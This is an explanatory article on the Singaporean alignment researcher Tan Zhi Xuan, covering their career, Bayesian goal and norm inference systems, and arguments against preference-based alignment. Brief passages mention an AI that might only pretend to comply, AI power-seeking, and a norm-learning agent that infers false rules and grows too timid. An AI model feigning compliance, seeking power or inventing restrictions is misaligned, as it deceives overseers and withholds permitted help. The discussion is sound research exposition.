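# Tan Zhi Xuan: career, research and public views on AI alignment

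## Yale, early research in Singapore and the way into AI alignment

Tan Zhi Xuan is a Singaporean computer scientist who works on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human goals, values or norms. They are an assistant professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS), and their research ranges from planning algorithms and cognitive science to moral philosophy. According to their personal website, Tan is their surname, they usually go by Xuan, and they use they/them or she/her pronouns. They publish as "Tan Zhi-Xuan", so citations list their later papers under Zhi-Xuan, though some of the earliest are under Tan.

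Xuan earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at Yale in 2018, then spent a little over a year at the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A\*STAR), Singapore's public research agency. They then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where they earned a master's degree in 2022 and a PhD in computer science in 2025. Vikash Mansinghka and Josh Tenenbaum advised their PhD. Xuan started their post at the National University of Singapore (NUS) in August 2025. The degree dates come from the NUS staff profile *TAN Zhi Xuan*.

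### The ideas behind the work

People seldom state their goals in full, and they state the rules they live by even less often. A machine meant to help them has to infer both from what they do and say. Xuan usually does this with Bayesian inference, which revises the probabilities of competing hypotheses by how well each predicts the evidence. Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar canteen thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a rule that diners return their trays. If 90 per cent of diners would return a tray under such a rule, and 30 per cent would do so without it, seeing one diner return a tray raises the probability of the rule to 75 per cent. Seeing a second diner do so raises it to 90 per cent.

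The tray rule is a social norm, a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. Inverse planning uses the same arithmetic to infer a person's likely goal, by working out which goal would have led a planner to act as they did. Someone who walks straight past the fridge to the cupboard, for example, is probably not after milk. These models soon become too intricate to solve by hand, so Xuan relies on probabilistic programming, which means writing a model with uncertain quantities as a program so that software can do the inference. Xuan's *Research Statement* presents Bayesian inverse planning as the framework for the whole research programme. The two early papers on norms predate most of these tools.

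### An effective altruism club

Xuan first came across AI alignment in an effective altruism group as an undergraduate and ran the group for a while, they recalled in *Beyond Preference Alignment*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and many of its members consider the risks of advanced AI a top priority. The Yale Daily News quoted Xuan, then a student, at a talk hosted by the Yale Effective Altruists. Xuan said they could find no good reason why someone from Singapore, where taxes are low, could not give as much as Swedes pay in tax.

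But Xuan told the interviewer that they had always been "slightly too leftist" to accept the movement wholesale, and that its moral case for treating alignment as the most important problem had not necessarily convinced them. They were drawn to alignment because they already liked moral philosophy and wanted to know how people learn human values and what it would take to specify a computational process for doing so. Xuan was recalling this years later, but the account fits the two early papers, which treat the learning of norms as a scientific and engineering problem.

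### A robot that learns who owns what

At Yale, Xuan worked with Jake Brawer and Brian Scassellati on how robots can learn about ownership. A robot that clears rubbish should throw away an empty can but keep a treasured photograph, and nobody can list in advance how it should treat every object. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) starts with a robot that reaches for a mug and hears someone call out that it is Casey's. The remark means that Casey owns the mug and that the robot should not move it. It also suggests a general rule about other people's things.

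Their system ran on Baxter, a two-armed robot. It used what people told it and what it could perceive of each object: its position, its colour and when each person had last handled it. From this evidence it inferred who owned the objects that nobody had claimed, and which general rules lay behind people's instructions. It stored ownership as probabilities. If there is a 75 per cent chance that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and a rule forbids throwing away anything with an owner, then there is also a 75 per cent chance that throwing away the wallet is forbidden. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that probability exceeds a threshold set by the user.

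Each time a person allowed or forbade an action on an object, a search procedure looked for conditions, such as colour or owner, that covered the forbidden cases but not the allowed ones. People could also state a rule directly, which the software narrowed to fit earlier examples but never widened, because someone who says "don't touch my stuff" may be leaving out "while I'm using it" but almost never means everybody's stuff.

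Guesses about owners came partly from resemblance, since objects that lie close together, or that the same person has recently handled, probably share an owner. They also came from the rules, by way of Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{owned} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{owned})\,P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

If a mug has a 30 per cent chance of being Casey's, and the only known rule forbids throwing away Casey's things, there is a 30 per cent chance that the rules protect the mug. That chance would be 100 per cent if the mug were certainly Casey's. When someone forbids the robot to throw the mug away, the formula gives 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so the mug must be Casey's. If the mug is red and a second rule forbids throwing away red things, the rules protect it whoever owns it. The formula then gives 1 × 0.3 / 1 = 0.3, so the ban leaves the chance that the mug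 is Casey's at 30 per cent.

This inference is circular, because an unexpected ban may mean either that the object has an owner or that the rules are incomplete. Tan and colleagues used a rule of thumb to choose between the two. If more than 10 per cent of people's instructions conflicted with the current rules, the software looked for new rules. Otherwise, it kept the rules and revised its estimate of ownership. They would have preferred to infer rules and ownership together, but they had no principled way to assign starting probabilities to rules.

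They tested the parts in simulation, with 20 coloured blocks and three people who owned five blocks each, and averaged the results over 100 trials. Three hidden rules governed what the robot could throw away, pick up or collect. When the software was given the owner of every block and a verdict on each one, the rules it learned were 99.5 per cent accurate. With verdicts on only a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, accuracy fell to 76.1 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for a robot that treats every action as allowed. The 76.1 per cent figure somewhat overstates how well the system did. Its F1 score, which balances catching forbidden actions against raising false alarms, fell from 0.995 to 0.519, and the rules it learned from so little evidence often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones.

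In a further test, the simulated robot had to clear all 20 blocks and was corrected after each mistake. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes when throwing blocks away, while a robot without norms would have made 15. The gain was smaller when collecting blocks, with 6.3 mistakes against 8.75. The Bayesian step did not improve the prediction of owners, which was about 90 per cent accurate with or without it. The test could hardly have shown a benefit, because people supplied the true owners along with the permissions. The paper reports that the step worked when people supplied permissions alone, but gives no figures.

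Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people’s stuff* described a video demonstration of the physical robot when the team presented the work at the AAAI conference in 2019. In the video, Xuan handled only the red blocks, told the robot to clear the table, and stopped it at the first red block by saying "That's mine." The robot then cleared everything except the red blocks, and later refused when Brawer told it to throw one of them out. It threw the block away once Brawer claimed it as his alone, because the system is designed to accept such claims without checking them. Matthias Scheutz, a robotics researcher at Tufts University who was not involved in the project, called it a good "first stab" but thought it was unclear whether the method would scale to rooms full of varied objects. The system learned rules only for its own actions, and only from what people told it. The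 team left learning norms from watching people's behavior for later work.

### Research engineer at A\*STAR

Xuan took up that problem in Singapore, where the psychologist Desmond Ong supervised them. They were a "post-baccalaureate Research Engineer" at A\*STAR from June 2018 to August 2019, according to Ong's curriculum vitae (Ong, 2025). A short biography in *Modeling emotion in complex stories* (Ong, Wu, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2019) confirms the title and places the job in the agency's Artificial Intelligence Initiative.

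Xuan also held A\*STAR's National Science Scholarship, which pays for study overseas in return for service in Singapore. The National University of Singapore dates the award to 2013, while A\*STAR's own profile, *Tan Zhi Xuan*, gives 2019–2025. Neither page explains the difference. The terms depend on the version of the scholarship. A\*STAR's *National Science Scholarship (BS-PhD)* covers both degrees and requires six years of service, including a year of research at the agency before the doctorate; a 2018 listing on the scholarship site BrightSparks gives the same terms. Under A\*STAR's *National Science Scholarship (PhD)*, scholars normally do the year of research before the doctorate and owe four years of service after it. The profiles do not specify which version Xuan held or whether the engineer's post counted as the required year, although it fell between the two degrees, as that year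 would.

Much of the work with Ong concerned emotion. The emotion paper introduced 193 video clips of people telling personal stories, with observers' moment-by-moment ratings of how good or bad the speaker felt, and tested how well computer models could reproduce the ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model, which used only the speaker's words, scored 0.42 on new clips, and a typical human rater scored 0.50. Ong and colleagues nonetheless thought that matching cues to labels missed how people understand feelings as responses to events, and recommended causal models of how emotions arise.

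Recordings of this sort often have gaps. In *Factorized Inference in Deep Markov Models for Incomplete Multimodal Time Series*, Tan, Soh and Ong (2019) developed a method to handle them. It estimates the hidden state behind several streams of data, such as video and sound, giving more weight to the more certain streams and leaving out any that are missing. The method performed well even when more than half of the data was missing.

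### Telling norms from desires

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) is about how an observer can tell whether people are following a norm or acting on their own desires. A diner who walks across a canteen to return a tray may be obeying a rule, or may just like returning trays, and one observation can't show which. But a norm applies to everyone present, so evidence about it accumulates across people in a way that evidence about one person's desire does not. If a second diner leaves a tray behind, the rule looks less likely, but if a third then tells the second off, it looks likely again.

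Tan and Ong wanted to know whether ordinary people reason like this, and how they think norms affect people. They modelled three possible folk theories as causal networks, each with an actor who may comply with a norm and a judge who may enforce it. In the first, norms affect behaviour both directly and by shaping desires. In the second, norms affect behaviour but not desires, which is roughly Kant's separation of duty from inclination. In the third, which follows Hume, only desires motivate people, so a norm has no effect unless someone wants to comply with it. They also used two simpler models, one with only desires and one with only norms.

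The experiment showed two illustrated stories to 200 Americans recruited online. In one, a diner leaves a tray behind and an onlooker may object; in the other, a pedestrian drops crumpled paper in the street. For each story, some participants judged how likely the norm and the desires were to begin with, and how each would affect behaviour. Their answers set the numbers in the models. Other participants saw the actions and inferred the norms and desires, and the models were used to predict those judgments. The correlations between prediction and judgment, where 1 is a perfect match, were as follows.

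| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires alone | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms alone | 0.384 | 0.461 |

People did combine evidence across individuals. As the models predicted, their confidence in the norm fell when they saw a violation and rose again when the onlooker objected. The evidence for choosing between the three theories is weaker. Tan and Ong favour the first, and their best evidence is that participants said directly that a norm changes what people want, and that it changes what people do even when the desire stays the same. The results from the litter story also support it, because the Humean model attributed too much of the littering to a wish to litter and so kept too much confidence in the norm. In the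 tray story, however, the favoured theory did worse than both of the others and no better than desires alone. Averaged over the two stories, it scored 0.939, against 0.931 for the second theory.

Tan and Ong suspected that participants had different theories of norms, and that averaging would hide those differences. Many participants were also sure that the norm existed before they had seen anyone act, so seeing people comply could do little to raise their confidence. Tan and Ong proposed repeating the experiment in a setting so unfamiliar that participants wouldn't know the rules beforehand. Tan returned to norm learning during the doctorate, with a model of artificial agents that learn norms from one another's behaviour, but Tan's first problem at MIT was how to infer a single person's goal.

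## Doctoral research at MIT: inferring goals, instructions and norms

Xuan worked in the groups of both their advisers at MIT, Vikash Mansinghka and Josh Tenenbaum. Mansinghka leads the Probabilistic Computing Project, which builds software and hardware with probability among the basic components, according to MIT's *Vikash Mansinghka*. Tenenbaum runs the Computational Cognitive Science lab. Science of Intelligence's *Josh Tenenbaum*, a profile from a German research cluster, describes him as best known for theories that treat human thinking as probabilistic inference. He, Chris Baker and Rebecca Saxe had proposed inverse planning in 2009 as an account of how people understand one another's actions. Xuan built their models in Gen, a probabilistic programming system from Mansinghka's group.

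The doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), has four parts: an algorithm that infers goals from actions, a system that adds language, a model of how agents learn norms, and the underlying software. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Leslie Kaelbling joined the two advisers on the committee, according to the notice for Xuan's *Thesis Defense*. During the doctorate, Xuan received one of a handful of places in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), which had 397 applicants, and MIT EECS's *EECS 2024 Awards* (2024) lists them as winner of the Paul L. Penfield Student Service Award.

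### Inferring goals from imperfect plans

Most earlier methods for inferring goals assumed that people act optimally, perhaps with some random noise. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) identified two problems with this assumption. First, people often fail because they did not plan far enough ahead. Someone who wastes their only key on the wrong door still wanted what was behind the right one. Second, the observer has to work out the best way to reach every possible goal before the person has even moved, which is infeasible in all but the simplest settings.

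Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), models a person who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. The simulated planner explores possible future states one at a time and gives up after a randomly drawn number of them. It picks the next state $s$ to explore with probability

$$P(s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s,g)}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting to that state, $h(s,g)$ is a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal $g$, and $\gamma$ sets how erratic the search is. When the search stops, the planner follows the route to the last state it picked. It plans again only when it reaches the end of that route or meets something it did not expect. Such a planner can easily walk into a dead end.

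The observer starts with a collection of hypotheses, each of which pairs a goal with a simulated partial plan. After every action, SIPS extends any plan that has run out. It then gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what happened and less to the others. Once a few hypotheses have most of the weight, it drops the weak ones and duplicates the strong ones. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses that contain it. Statisticians call this procedure particle filtering, or sequential Monte Carlo. It saves a lot of computation because the observer never has to plan much further ahead than the simulated person does.

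An example with invented numbers shows why an observer should allow for bad planning. Suppose someone in a maze wants either gem A or gem B, and the observer initially considers the two equally likely. The person makes two moves, each of which has probability 0.8 if they want A and 0.2 if they want B. The odds in favour of A are now (0.8 / 0.2)², or 16 to 1. Then the person makes a misstep, which has probability 0.3 if they want B. If the observer assumes that anyone who wants A plans perfectly, the misstep has probability 0 under A, and the observer has to rule A out whatever the person does next. If the observer assumes a fallible planner and gives the misstep a probability of 0.1 under A, the odds become 16 × 0.1 / 0.3, or about 5.3 to 1, and A still has a probability of about 84 per cent.

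Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on four simulated tasks. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger across a grid. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent collects single-use keys in a maze to reach one of three gems. In Block Words, it stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and in Intrusion Detection, it attacks up to ten computer servers with one of 20 goals. The baseline was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which first calculates how an agent with each goal would behave throughout the task and then infers which goal fits the observed actions. In most of the tasks, this calculation did not converge within its limit of 250,000 steps. The team therefore added an "oracle" version that is given the agent's whole path in advance, information no live system would have.

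The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions, and its average computing time per action.

| Task | SIPS | Baseline | Oracle | SIPS time | Baseline time | Oracle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67% | 92% | 86% | 2.55 s | 0.16 s | 0.12 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.86 s | 154 s | 7.01 s |
| Block Words | 91% | 56% | 96% | 4.15 s | 63.6 s | 2.12 s |
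| Intrusion Detection | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28.0 s | 1,069 s | 6.00 s |

SIPS was far more accurate than the ordinary baseline in three of the four tasks, and between 15 and 179 times faster. It was less accurate and slower in Taxi, which is small enough to solve completely. Xuan's research statement gives higher speeds, citing this paper for the claims that SIPS handles 10 to 75 actions per second and runs 100 to 1,000 times faster than such baselines. Xuan may be describing later versions of the software.

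The accuracy figures are also somewhat too high, because SIPS's own model of a planner generated the imperfect paths in the test, with the same settings. The team checked for this with paths from five people. SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem task and 73 per cent in Block Words, so it can handle human planning, at least in small puzzles.

SIPS also made inferences like those of human observers. Eight people watched ten paths in the gem maze, and their guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with the oracle's. In one path, the agent picks up a key that makes the yellow gem seem the likely goal, then turns back to fetch a second key. At that point, people and SIPS switched to the blue gem, while the oracle stayed with yellow because its model treats turning back as random noise. The sample was very small, and the paper describes the study as a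 pilot.

Xuan and their co-authors did this work for the sake of AI alignment, because a machine meant to help people achieve what they value must not take a failure as proof that they never wanted to succeed. They also thought it highly likely that governments, militaries and the security industry would use mature versions of the technology for surveillance or manipulation.

### From 20 goals to 800

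The first version of SIPS needed a list of possible goals, which had at most 20 entries in the tests, whereas people can infer goals without a list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) removed the list from Block Words. The agent could be spelling any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which gave between 145 and 807 possible goals.

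After each action, their extension uses letter statistics to guess how the partial word on the table will be completed, then uses inverse planning to test whether someone who wanted that word would have acted this way. If "ink" is already stacked, the algorithm guesses "pink". But if the agent then puts a T on top of the P, the algorithm drops "pink", because a person spelling it would have no reason to bury a letter they needed.

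The fastest version was about as accurate as exact inference over every word, and took 0.08 seconds per action instead of 7.31. On average, it gave the true word a probability of 0.177, compared with 0.153 for exact inference. But it kept only two hypotheses at a time, so its answers varied a lot from run to run. With 20 hypotheses, the variation fell by about two-thirds, and each action took 0.44 seconds. These figures support the research statement's claims about the extension.

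Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran the task with 100 people and scored the overlap between the models' guesses and the participants' on a scale from 0 to 1. The extended SIPS scored 0.33 to 0.36, exact inference 0.31, and guessing without the planning check 0.30 to 0.32. These gaps are small, especially since the team had tuned the models' settings to match people's answers, and the overlap between two halves of the participants was 0.44. The mistakes are stronger evidence of a resemblance to people. When the word was "chump", most people didn't guess it until the last block, and neither did the version with two hypotheses. Exact inference, which evaluates every word from the start, predicted it earlier.

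### Instructions that leave things out

People who want help usually speak as well as act. Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Plan Search (CLIPS), which Xuan developed with Lance Ying, then at Harvard, uses both their words and their actions to choose how to help. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" without saying how many.

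CLIPS assumes that the speaker has a plan for both parties and mentions a few important steps of it. For each candidate plan $\pi$, it lists the short commands $c$ that the speaker might want to convey, written in a formal notation. A language model that has seen a few commands paired with ordinary sentences then estimates how likely someone would be to express each command in the words $u$ that the speaker used. Adding these up gives the probability of the sentence under the plan:

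$$P(u \mid \pi) = \sum_{c} P(u \mid c)\,P(c \mid \pi)$$

Someone planning to lay three places is fairly likely to ask for forks and knives, while someone planning to fetch wine glasses is very unlikely to. The request would fit a table for two or four just as well. The number comes from the plates, since someone laying the table for two has little reason to put out a third. CLIPS multiplies the two kinds of evidence and fetches three forks and three knives. The language model only scores sentences and does not choose the assistant's actions.

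If the goal is still unclear, CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost across the remaining goals. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red door to be opened, but there are two, and CLIPS chooses the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want. CLIPS also has to avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that has been standing still might infer that the person's goal requires no help.

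The main test used 30 problems in a version of the gem maze with four gems and an assistant. A hundred people each judged 15 of the problems, saying which gem the person wanted and how the assistant should help. GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, received the same instructions. One cut-down version of CLIPS used only the words, and another used only the actions.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Correlation with people's goal judgments |
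|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 |

GPT-4V scored barely above 0.25, the score for a blind guess. This is weak evidence about what current models can do, because GPT-4V is old and the comparison was uneven. It saw only the final frame of an animation that people watched in full, and it had to read the maze from a picture, whereas CLIPS worked from an exact symbolic description. The comparison between CLIPS and its two cut-down versions is stronger evidence, because only the available information differs. CLIPS also did better than both versions in 25 problems set in a simulated household, where it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the version that used only words and 0.25 for the one that used only actions. The forks and knives example comes from this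 second set, on which the team tested neither GPT-4V nor human raters.

Ying, Xuan and colleagues have since compared the approach with somewhat newer models on a related task. The research statement describes a system that infers what someone believes as well as what they want, and evaluates statements about those beliefs. Its evaluations of sentences about a person searching a maze for hidden keys correlated highly with human judgments. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro did worse, though they too are now well behind the best models.

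CLIPS evaluates every possible goal and plan in turn, which becomes impossible as their number grows. The version in the paper also could not ask clarifying questions, although the research statement suggests that CLIPS's uncertainty allows it to do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left that for future work.

### Learning rules from what others pass up

The third part of the thesis returns to the question behind Xuan's 2019 study of norms in a canteen, but with artificial agents as the learners. Xuan worked on it with Ninell Oldenburg of the University of Copenhagen, whom they mentored on a summer research fellowship, according to Xuan's website, *Xuan (Tan Zhi Xuan)*. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a framework called a norm-augmented Markov game. A Markov game is a standard model of several agents who act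 in a shared world, each for its own reward. In the norm-augmented version, every agent also assumes that the others may be following a common set of norms while they pursue their own interests.

That assumption lets an agent learn from actions that seem to go against self-interest. Agents in the simulation earn rewards by eating apples. If one of them passes up apples on another's land, a ban on taking apples from other people's land explains this better than pure selfishness does. The learner predicts how a reward-seeking planner would behave with and without each candidate norm, and updates the norm's probability after every action it sees. As in the canteen study, it pools evidence from everyone it watches.

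In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. Two were prohibitions, and three were obligations attached to roles, such as the cleaner's duty to clean the river when it gets dirty. From 68 candidate norms, the newcomer learned most of the five within 300 steps. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, which reached an average confidence of only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so they looked like agents who had no such duty.

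Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare those 300 steps with the "millions" that earlier systems needed to learn norms by trial and error, a figure they took from previous work. That is roughly 3,000 to 30,000 times as many steps. The research statement gives the reduction as six to seven orders of magnitude, which would be correct only if the earlier systems needed hundreds of millions of steps or more.

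The newcomer also inferred norms that were not in force, a habit that would make an assistant too timid. By the end it had learned 83 per cent of the norms in force, but only 32 per cent of the norms it had learned were real. Some of the false norms overlapped with true ones. Others came from coincidence. For example, the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55 per cent polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving around at such times was forbidden.

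A second experiment tested whether norms outlive the agents who follow them. Six agents had limited lifespans, and a novice replaced each one that died. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when they lived for 600. Each role had only two holders, so a novice had one example to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, and they often abandoned long tasks halfway through, which left others even less to observe.

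When three agents started with no norms at all, they still converged on a shared set, though many of the norms served no purpose. But groups that followed the five norms in the first experiment collected more reward and kept their orchards alive, mostly because of the cleaning duties. In every experiment, the agents complied because Oldenburg and Xuan had given them a preference for doing so, and no agent was punished for breaking a rule. The model covers how agents learn the rules, but not why they would obey them.

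### The software underneath

All of these systems need a fast planner because SIPS and CLIPS simulate planning repeatedly for each possible goal. Xuan's master's thesis was PDDL.jl, software that runs problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for what each action requires and changes. According to the research statement, PDDL.jl is up to 36 times as fast as two other planning systems, Pyperplan and ENHSP, and within a factor of ten of Fast Downward, one of the fastest. Xuan also wrote GenParticleFilters.jl, which adds particle filtering to Gen, with separate components for creating, weighing, discarding and reviving hypotheses. The Block Words extension used both packages, and it proposes new words after every action by using one of these components with a custom guesser.

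Xuan also applied particle filtering to language models, with Alexander Lew, Gabriel Grand and Mansinghka. Their method extends several partial texts at once and drops those that break a rule of grammar or meaning, so a programmer can impose constraints that a prompt alone cannot guarantee.

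## The argument against aligning AI to preferences

The systems Xuan built at MIT infer what a person wants so that a machine can help them get it. But over the same years, Xuan argued that giving people what they want is the wrong target for AI alignment as a whole. In a November 2020 talk at an effective altruism conference, Xuan imagined asking a superintelligent chatbot to make everyone happy. The chatbot offers to keep people in permanent bliss on heroin. If it is told to satisfy people's preferences instead, it asks what to do about someone who can't bear to hurt animals but keeps eating meat. If it is told to go by what this person would want after more thought, it predicts that they would come to favour human extinction for the sake of other species.

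### Five tendencies and a Confucian alternative

Xuan thought alignment researchers were tackling such problems with a narrow range of philosophical ideas, and described five tendencies in their work. Researchers stored knowledge in neural networks rather than explicit symbols (connectionism). They modelled people as learners from reward rather than as reasoners (behaviourism). Following Hume, they assumed that desires motivate people, which leaves little room for commitments or principles. They equated rationality with maximising expected value, although philosophers have also counted logic and argument as part of it. And they assumed that value lies in outcomes (consequentialism). Xuan admitted that the list was subjective, and suspected that the success of deep learning had encouraged the first three tendencies and that the other two came from economics, computer science and effective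 altruism.

Xuan gave four reasons for drawing on more philosophical traditions. Researchers who look only at familiar philosophy may miss useful ideas. People who are unsure which moral view is right should not rely on only one. AI also needs the support of people who disagree about ethics. The fourth reason, which Xuan found most compelling, was respect for people's freedom to choose their own values and ideals.

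Their main example was *li*, the Confucian idea of ritual propriety. Game theorists usually explain norms as the product of individual preferences, saying that people adopt rules that help them coordinate. Xuan favoured a Confucian reading, in which many norms come first and shape what individuals value. A bow, for instance, can express respect only where people share the convention that it does. Xuan found a similar idea in the work of the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, which made them more sympathetic to a tradition they had grown up finding "really pointless and oppressive", though they still thought some norms were oppressive. If many values are social from the start, an AI has to model how people acquire values, through observation, instruction, ritual and punishment, as well as learn each person's values and balance them.

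### Does an AI need to know what is good?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that pluralism would matter if the plan were to define human values and have an AI maximise them. But he saw alignment as the more modest problem of building systems that do a specific task in the way people meant, which doesn't require anyone to define the good. Markets, governments and public pressure would determine how people use the systems, as they do with other technologies.

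Xuan also wanted to avoid AI that optimises the whole world, but doubted that Shah's version was much easier. Doing a task as intended takes common sense, which includes a sense of how to treat other people. To follow instructions sensibly, a care robot needs some idea of what is considerate. Xuan argued that common sense is therefore normative, and that learning it raises many of the same philosophical problems as defining the good.

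Shah replied that children learn common sense without any theory of ethics. He also thought mistakes would matter less on his approach, because an AI that maximises a slightly wrong definition of the good could do enormous harm, while one that avoids extreme optimisation can get by with a rougher understanding. This is a strong answer to the claim that the two problems are about equally hard. But everyday tasks still involve value judgments, and Xuan's later work is largely about who should make them.

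### What should AI owe to us?

As an alternative, Xuan proposed basing alignment on contractualism in *What Should AI Owe To Us?*, a talk posted in September 2022. Contractualism is the view that right conduct follows principles that the people affected could reasonably agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* mostly uses the term for American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, but Xuan uses it for a wider family of views based on agreement.

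Under the proposal, people would decide together what roles AI should play and which norms go with each role. Engineers would then build systems that comply with those norms, even when the wording is vague or incomplete. A smart energy grid might have to be fair to all citizens as well as efficient, while a personal assistant might have to protect its user's privacy and refuse to help them harass someone. Xuan compared this to a passage in the *Analects* where Confucius says good government requires lords, ministers, fathers and sons to act according to their roles. Xuan did not want imperial China's hierarchy, and thought people should define the roles themselves.

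The proposal also reflects a preference for decentralised politics. Xuan expected many AI systems with many owners, and thought such a future could be desirable. They rejected the idea that coordination is so hard that having one company build powerful AI first is the least bad option. They pointed instead to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets, which would speed up rule-making for new technologies, and to Divya Siddarth's work on collective decision-making.

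Xuan also suspected that agents that use contractualist reasoning would be less inclined to seek power. Xuan borrowed an idea from the economist John Roemer, who considers people fishing in a shared lake. In standard game theory, each person asks whether to catch 10 per cent more while everyone else's catch stays the same, and the answer is often yes. In Roemer's version, each person asks whether they would want everybody to catch 10 per cent more. If that would empty the lake, they hold back, even if they care only about themselves. Unlimited power-seeking fails the same test, because everyone would lose if everyone did it. Xuan offered this as a conjecture and left the details for later work.

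One reader worried that AI that copied what society already does could hold back moral progress. Xuan answered that AI should instead follow what society would agree to after deliberation in which people justify their claims to one another. The reader then asked how that deliberation would work. Under majority rule, 60 per cent of the public could agree to exploit the other 40 per cent, while requiring unanimity might never produce a decision. This is a weak point in the proposal, which relies heavily on an idealised discussion that nobody can hold. Another reader said that a capable AI might only pretend to comply. Xuan replied that the talk was about choosing the right target, and that getting a system to pursue it is a separate problem.

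### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, gave the argument its fullest form. Xuan wrote the paper, published in *Philosophical Studies*, with Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton. Its target is preferentism, the view that human values are preferences and that AI should be aligned to satisfy them. They break the view into four assumptions:

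- People act, at least roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and AI should do the same.
- An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They dispute the first assumption, arguing that people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Xuan's models of people who plan only a little way ahead are one response to this. But a better model of mistakes would still leave out why people prefer what they do. A preference only ranks options, whereas people choose for reasons, such as honesty, beauty or health. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then acts.

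Sometimes people cannot weigh their values against each other. The paper gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Such cases are also the basis of the argument against expected utility.

### When neither job is better

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they were maximising the expected value of such a function. One condition is completeness, which requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

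Suppose someone is choosing between job A, a secure post in the civil service, and job B, playing in a touring band. They prefer neither. The civil service then offers slightly more pay, which turns A into A+. They prefer A+ to A, of course, but still can't choose between A+ and B. No utility function can represent this:

- If $U(A) > U(B)$, they would prefer A, and if $U(A) < U(B)$, they would prefer B.
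- If $U(A) = U(B)$, then $U(A^+) > U(A) = U(B)$, so the small raise would settle the choice.

The usual objection is that other people could exploit such a person. Someone who starts with A+ might swap it for B, since they prefer neither, and then swap B for A, ending up in their original job without the raise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, under which a person never accepts an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up A+, the person refuses A and loses nothing. The rule makes choices depend on the past, which conflicts with a principle of rationality that Johan Gustafsson uses in the most thorough defence of the exploitation argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this conflict counts against his principle.

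They also argue that maximising utility is often computationally infeasible, and that the theory predicts little on its own. Almost any behaviour, including that of a machine that does nothing, fits some utility function.

*Why Not Subagents?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, raised a different objection. An agent with incomplete preferences resembles a committee in which every member has a veto. If the members expect many decisions, they can all do better on average by agreeing in advance to give way on some in return for getting their way on others. This agreement fills the gaps in the committee's preferences, so an agent with incomplete preferences would have a reason to complete them.

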